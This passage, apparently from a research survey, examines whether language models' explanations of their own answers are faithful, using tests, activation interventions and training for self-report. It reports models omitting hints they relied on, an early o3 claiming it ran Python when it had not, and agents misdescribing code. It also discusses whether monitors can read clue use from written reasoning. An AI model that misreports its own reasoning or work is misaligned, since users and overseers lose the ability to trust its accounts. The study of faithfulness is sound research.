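In tests of 11 older models on three tasks, average CC-SHAP scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35. GPT-2 got the highest score, on a two-way choice that it answered no better than chance. Parcalabescu and Frank regard similar contributions as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and they call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency. CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example and needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide. Admoni, Amir and colleagues have since built a much larger collection of such comparisons in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. They also find that explanations often emphasise different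 features from those behind the answer.

### Testing whether the explanation is enough

An explanation may name real influences and still leave out too much to account for the output. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, describes a test for this. The model answers a question and explains its answer. It then uses the explanation to write other inputs to which the same explanation could apply, and answers those too. The researchers compare the new outputs with the original. If the outputs vary a lot, the explanation did not contain enough information to determine the answer.

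For the survey, suppose the model explains 60.0% by saying that it divided 120 satisfied customers by 200 respondents. One table with those totals has 99 satisfied out of 150 in the North (66.0%) and 21 out of 50 in the South (42.0%). Dividing the totals gives 60.0%, but averaging the two regional percentages gives 54.0%. If the model reports 54.0% for this table, it isn't behaving as its explanation implies, and the explanation fails.

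Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which other inputs are considered. "The North was at 65.0%" would be enough to explain 60.0% if the South were always at 55.0%, but not if the South's share varied. Nguyen and colleagues prove a general version of this point, so they let the model choose the inputs. They consider this favourable to the model, but most explanations were still insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did little better.

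A model might fail because it wrote poor alternatives, though, rather than because its explanation was wrong. Passing doesn't show which method the model used either. An explanation that merely repeated the answer could pass, because the model would write tables for which it also gives 60.0%.

### Intervening inside the network

The most direct test is to look for the claimed step in the model's activations, suppress it, and see whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. Attribution graphs can suggest where to look, as they did for Haiku. If the answer changes as predicted, this supports the explanation, provided that comparable interventions elsewhere in the model don't have the same effect. Eftekharizadeh showed with scrambled labels that this control is necessary.

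Failing to find the step is weaker evidence, because current tools leave part of the computation unexplained. These tests require access to the model's internals, so people who use a commercial assistant can't run them.

### Can faithfulness be measured at all?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that the existing tests do not suit self-explanations. Most of these tests change the input and observe the output, which makes sense only under three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models break all three.

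Tests of a method explanation can rest on three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is hard to apply to a model that can give different answers and explanations each time it runs. The second is that a model decides similar cases alike only if its reasoning is similar, yet removing a comma can change a model's answer. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently to the answer. A language model may instead ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. For example, some models still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses it. An altered text can also look so odd that the model refuses to answer.

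These problems are serious for any verdict based on a single run, but most of them can be measured. Researchers can run the original input many times, make irrelevant changes such as removing a comma, and require that changing the cited factor have a clearly larger effect than either. The position paper calls for evaluations that account for randomness and sensitivity to wording. It also concedes that if a model cites a feature but its prediction stays the same without it, that can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

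The best reply comes from Mayne and colleagues, who showed that explanations help an observer predict a model's answers to related cases. Most of their paired cases came from real datasets, so the test did not depend on corrupted text. Herrewijnen and colleagues do not discuss such tests. They prefer to judge explanations by whether people can act on them, but they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs a test of faithfulness.

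Parcalabescu and Frank argue that every test comparing outputs measures only self-consistency. The tests also give conflicting results. On one task, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1 to 65 percent, depending on the test. Findings on model size conflict too. Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models explain themselves much better, while Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak relationship. The tests may be measuring different properties under the same name.

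In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) evaluated seven tests on models whose reasons they had tried to fix in advance. In one task, a model counts how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is 2. If researchers make a model treat countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture, the answer is still 2, but for a different reason. A good test should give the explanation that matches the altered model a higher score than one that doesn't. All seven tests often did no better than chance. In the main experiments, however, the researchers altered the models through instructions in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves, so the results may not carry over to explanations that models write on their own.

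Even a clear result can be disputed. In a second paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation that omits a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. They found that part of a hint's influence can pass through written reasoning that never mentions it. For instance, if a user suggests 60%, the model might choose the plain average because it comes to 60%. The written working would then be a real step towards the answer, but it would leave out why the model chose that method.

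When one small model generated 16 explanations for each question, it had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once. If every attempt were equally likely to mention the hint, a rate of only 13 percent per attempt would produce that result (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and a user normally sees just one explanation. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference to the chance of a mention.

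Much of this dispute matters less for a simple calculation. The altered survey table looks like any other table, and the user knows in advance that pooling gives 62.5% and averaging gives 60.0%. Repeated runs can then show which method the model tends to use, even if nobody knows what happened in its activations. For a risk score, the user has no such list of possible formulas, so the verdict on the explanation depends far more on what the user changes and by how much.

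## Under what conditions can an explanation be relied on?

Running two tables 20 times each is a lot of work for one percentage, so it would help if readers could tell from the circumstances whether to believe an explanation. Four circumstances might help: software recorded the calculation, the model couldn't have reached the answer without writing out its steps, the developers trained it to explain itself, or the figures in the explanation have to add up to the result. A record of the calculation helps the most, and figures that have to add up help the least.

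### Explaining code from the record

Suppose the model works out overall satisfaction in the customer survey by running one of these two lines of Python, with each customer's answer stored as 1 or 0:

- `df["satisfied"].mean()`
- `df.groupby("region")["satisfied"].mean().mean()`

One line of code averages over all customers and returns 61.0%. The other averages within each region, then averages the two regional results, and returns 60.0%. A reader who doesn't program could easily miss the difference.

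Software can describe the code by replacing each command, which has a fixed meaning, with a fixed phrase, such as "find the share satisfied in each region, then average those shares". Because the software works only from the code, it can't describe the textbook method when the code does something else. Sarkar accepts descriptions of this kind, and Moxia produces them for mathematical questions.

A language model could write a more readable account than fixed phrases, which would become tedious in a script of several hundred lines. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (Pan, Meng and Suk, 2026) describes a model doing this under tight restrictions. A conventional statistical program estimates how much an advanced maths course raises each American student's chance of going to a four-year college. It then splits the estimate into a ledger: the average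 effect for all students, an amount added or subtracted for each important characteristic, and a residual for whatever is left over. A language model turns the ledger into a paragraph, using only the ledger's numbers and a few stock phrases about general patterns. Software checks every paragraph against the ledger and rejects any that don't match. Producing about 7,300 accepted paragraphs cost less than $4.

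The software check is important because a model can misreport a record in its input. Pan and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of credit-scoring explanations in which language models received each factor's contribution but still reversed the sign of some, despite careful prompts. Agents that run code also often misdescribe it. Including a record in the model's input makes an accurate explanation possible and gives the reader something to check, but doesn't guarantee accuracy.

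If the user asks "how did you get 60.0%?" after the system has discarded the working, the model can only offer a likely method, and it may invent one, as the early version of o3 did when it claimed to have run Python. A user who has the code should paste it in and ask what it calculates. They can then test the reply by running the code on the table with the enlarged North, where the two methods give different results. One run is enough because this code gives the same result every time.

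Even a perfect description of the code may not explain the number in the reply, because the model may not have used the code's result. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits each. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, but it still made errors when it didn't run any or copied the result incorrectly. Tracing the number in the reply to its source would reveal either problem.

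### Tasks that need the written steps

If a model can't reach an answer without writing out its steps, it must be making some use of what it writes. Its written reasoning should then be a better guide to how it reached the answer.

In August 2025, METR gave models questions that they could not feasibly answer without a clue. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model had used it. Models mostly failed to mention the hints in Anthropic's tests, but they could use those hints without written reasoning, for example by copying a professor's answer.

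Detecting that a model used a clue establishes only one fact about how it reached its answer. The model's working for the survey could show clearly that it used the two regional percentages but still misstate how it combined them.

The survey probably doesn't meet the condition anyway, because current models can do much harder calculations without writing out any steps. In December 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had models answer competition maths problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of solving problems that would take a typical entrant in the AIME, an American school competition, about three and a half minutes. That time is rough, because Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long the problems would take people, but averaging 65.0 and 55.0 is far easier than solving them. A model that writes "65.0 + 55.0 = 120.0" before answering 60.0% may not have needed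 that line.

Models can solve a growing range of problems without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this range by how long humans need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. That task length doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. An earlier study found that it doubled every 182 days for software tasks when models wrote out their reasoning. Redwood Research attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. So the hardest tasks that models can now do generally require written steps, though models can do more and more easy tasks without them.

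Models still find long sums difficult without written working. When Bie and colleagues told models to "Write just the answer", accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. In many of these errors, the model had either in effect shifted one number a few places relative to the other or got a carry wrong next to a column that added up to 9 or 10. These two mistakes accounted for 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 percent of GPT-5's.

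The carrying errors looked like independent accidents. If a model has a probability *p* of mishandling each borderline column, it gets through a sum with *n* of them unharmed with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 percent per column, a model would make no carrying errors in about 82 percent of sums with 20 borderline columns. Accuracy therefore declines gradually as sums get longer, and there is no particular length at which a model begins to need to write out its working. The decline is also uneven. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it processes digits in groups of three. Some of the models may also have used hidden reasoning before answering, so these results don't show exactly what a network can do without intermediate steps.

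Text can also help a model without describing its calculation. In another experiment, Redwood Research put filler such as "1 2 3" between a competition problem and Opus 4.5's immediate answer, and the share of correct answers rose from 45 to 51 percent. Repeating the problem worked about as well. The filler contains no information about how to solve the problem, so the benefit must come from something other than its content. When a model needs to write before it can answer, some of the benefit might therefore come from having more text, and not only from the steps it writes. The effect is small and doesn't justify dismissing all written reasoning.

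More reasoning doesn't guarantee a better explanation either. Mayne and colleagues found limited benefit from having models reason harder in their study of predictions from tables. A user who sees only a summary of the reasoning, as with o3, also can't inspect the steps, even if the model needed them to reach its answer.

### Models trained to explain themselves

Ordinary training doesn't require a model to describe its own decisions correctly, but developers can add training that does. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess.

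They invented choices for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo, and his two options always differed in the same five respects, including floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each feature a random weight from −100 to +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo as a large one. He chose the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

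Here *x* is the value of a feature, adjusted to a common scale, and *w* is its weight. The models learned from 50 choices per character but never saw the weights. They then made new choices, which the researchers used to estimate the weights the models were using. These estimates correlated strongly with the intended weights (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini).

The models had to state how heavily they weighed each feature, in separate conversations that contained none of their own choices. The researchers then gave them a second round of training, in which the correct answer was the list of weights. They trained on 50 characters and tested on the other 50, then swapped the groups. The table shows the correlation between the stated and estimated weights.

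| Stated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training to report weights as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| For preferences it already had, before training to report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| For preferences it already had, after training to report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models could evidently report something about how they chose, and training them to do so improved their reports. The improvement carried over to characters whose weights they had not been trained to report, and to 100 new kinds of decision for which the researchers had not instilled any preferences.

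A correlation of 0.74 means that the stated weights account for only about 55 percent of the variation in the estimated ones (0.74² ≈ 0.55). Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still get a correlation of 1. If a model with this training told the company that complaints made up 40 percent of a customer's risk score, the company could treat complaints as important but shouldn't rely on the 40 percent figure. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for human choices is about 0.80, so people don't do much better.

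The results for existing preferences are also harder to interpret. General knowledge of what people like may have helped a model describe its existing ideas about what a character would want, though it could not have helped with Macbeth's random weights. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect at all, because learning to choose in a certain way might also teach a model to describe itself as choosing that way. They tested only choices between options with several features, and they averaged ten reports for each character, so a single explanation of a single score could be less accurate.

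*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trains models to describe what happens inside them. The researchers used interpretability tools to establish facts about a model, then trained a copy of it to state them. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The trained copy had to say whether the answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what.

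In another task, the researchers had the model complete "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The copy had to predict how this would affect the answer. The table gives the share of completely correct predictions about Qwen3-8B.

| Model making the predictions | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
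| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The hint changed the answer in about half the questions, but the untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time. This is consistent with the earlier finding that models rarely mention hints, and shows that training can fix much of the problem.

Qwen's advantage over Llama suggests that a model learns to explain itself more easily than it learns to explain another model, though a closely related model may do equally well. In a third task, models described which inputs activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. A trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100 and the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74.1. The researchers think that similarity between the activations of the explaining model and the model being explained matters more than the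 explaining model's size.

The skill extended to features not included in training. However, the researchers trained a separate explainer for each task, so the study doesn't show that practice with hints would help a model explain a sum. Training for that would require many verified accounts of how the model adds, and tracing even one short prompt by hand can take hours. The researchers warn that in high-stakes settings people must always check such explanations against more rigorous methods.

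### Explanations that add up

Pan and colleagues trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on the ledgers and paragraphs from the first stage, so that schools could run it on a laptop without the statistical program. The trained model receives only a student's characteristics and has to write the estimate, ledger and paragraph itself. The average effect, the contributions and the residual must add up to the estimate, a property called arithmetic closure.

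The two ledgers below are for one student. The effects are percentage-point changes in the student's chance of going to a four-year college.

| Term | Statistical program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | +22.89 | +22.89 |
| Maths score combined with school climate | −1.56 | +7.31 |
| Maths score | −4.09 | Not mentioned |
| Private school | −4.63 | −4.63 |
| Socioeconomic status | +3.82 | +3.83 |
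| Expects to complete a bachelor's degree | +3.06 | +3.06 |
| Male | Not mentioned | +1.47 |
| Left over (residual) | +2.01 | −1.01 |
| **Total: the estimate for this student** | **+21.50** | **+32.92** |

Both columns add up exactly, but the language model's estimate is about 50% larger than the program's. In the program's ledger, the combination of maths score and school climate slightly reduces the effect. In the model's ledger, it increases the effect and is the largest contribution, and it is described in the accompanying paragraph as the strongest driver of the benefit. The error was larger for this student than for most, but a counsellor could not have detected it from the arithmetic.

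Closure, meaning that the figures add up to the output, is a weak test because the residual can be set to make up any difference. For the customer with a 70 percent risk of leaving, a model could write that the base rate is 20 points, her complaints add 25, her expiring contract adds 20 and the residual is 5. It could also write, with the same base rate, that her age adds 30, her low spending adds 15 and the residual is 5. Both versions add up to 70. Checking the sum can therefore show that at least one figure is wrong, but it can't confirm that the reasons are true.

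Pan and colleagues know this, and their audit has three further layers. They checked the model against the statistical program on 1,834 students whom it had not seen in training:

| Layer | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The ledger adds up and the paragraph matches it | 98.8% passed in full; 99.7% of ledgers added up |
| Reasons | The model cites the characteristics that influenced the program's estimate | The top reason matched for 80.6% of students |
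| Decisions | The model gives the same recommendation as the program | 98.1% agreed |
| Harm | The model doesn't recommend the course to students whom it would harm | Measurable only in simulations |

The model's decision score of 98.1 percent is high only because the program recommended the course to nearly all students. The model recommended it to everyone, including the 34 students the program advised against taking it.

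For the simulations, the researchers generated students for whom they knew the true effect of a treatment. They trained one model on the true effects and another on the statistical program's imperfect estimates. These are the results for simulations in which the treatment harmed only about 3 percent of students:

| Measure | Trained on true effects | Trained on the program's estimates |
|---|---|---|
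| Correlation with the true effect | 0.925 | 0.723 |
| Cited characteristics that were irrelevant | 0% | 26.3% |
| Harmed students for whom the model recommended treatment | 28.9% | 100% |
| Ledgers that added up | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The explanations became much worse, while the share of ledgers that added up stayed about the same. Most of the deterioration came from the statistical program, which itself recommended treatment for 92.6 percent of the harmed students. Each condition had only five simulations, but the contrast is large enough to show that a ledger that adds up is not evidence of a correct explanation.

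It isn't evidence of a faithful explanation either, although the ledger might still describe part of the language model's process. The model writes the contributions before the estimate, so it may have reached 32.92 points by adding up the terms. In that case, the ledger would accurately describe the model's last step, even though the terms are wrong for this student. Alternatively, the model may have settled on an estimate early and chosen a residual to make the terms add up to it. A researcher could test whether the model adds up the terms by changing one contribution before it writes the estimate, then checking whether the estimate changes by the same amount. Even if it did, the test wouldn't explain where the +7.31 came from.

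### Which check each request needs

None of these conditions makes a substantive explanation reliable. In the college study, the estimated benefit was largest for students with low maths scores and low socioeconomic status. The ledger doesn't show why, and Pan and colleagues warn readers not to treat its terms as causal mechanisms. Even the claim that the course helps assumes that the researchers measured everything that influences both taking the course and going to college, and the data can't test that assumption. The researchers therefore looked for support outside their data and found that a 2015 study of an earlier group of American students had reached similar conclusions.

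The survey needs outside evidence too. Besides measuring the queues, the company would need some evidence that shorter queues make customers happier, for example from branches that added staff.

The next table sets out what a reader can rely on for each kind of request, depending on how the model produced the number.

| Origin of the number | Summary | Method explanation | Substantive explanation |
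|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly | Reliable if the words match the table, but the figures may be wrong. Compare the figures with an outside source. | Describes how such figures are usually obtained. Repeat the calculation, then try a table on which rival methods give different results. | A hypothesis. Find data on the proposed cause. |
| Worked out in text | Reliable if the words match the result and the arithmetic is right. Recalculate from the original figures. | More reliable if the task needs the steps and the user can see all of them. Change a step or an input and see whether the answer follows. | A hypothesis, even if the arithmetic is right. Find data on the proposed cause. |
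| Prediction or score | Reliable as a restatement of the score, but not as evidence that the score is right. Compare past scores with what happened. | Some guide to which features matter, but a poor guide to thresholds and exact weights. Change one feature at a time in new conversations. | May reflect common beliefs about such cases. Test the proposed cause on real cases. |
| Result of code | Reliable once each figure matches the right entry in the output. Check the labels as well as the digits. | Reliable if it comes from the code that ran and software or a person has checked it. Run the code on a small table with a known answer. | A correct calculation doesn't establish a cause. Use an experiment or a comparison that rules out other causes. |
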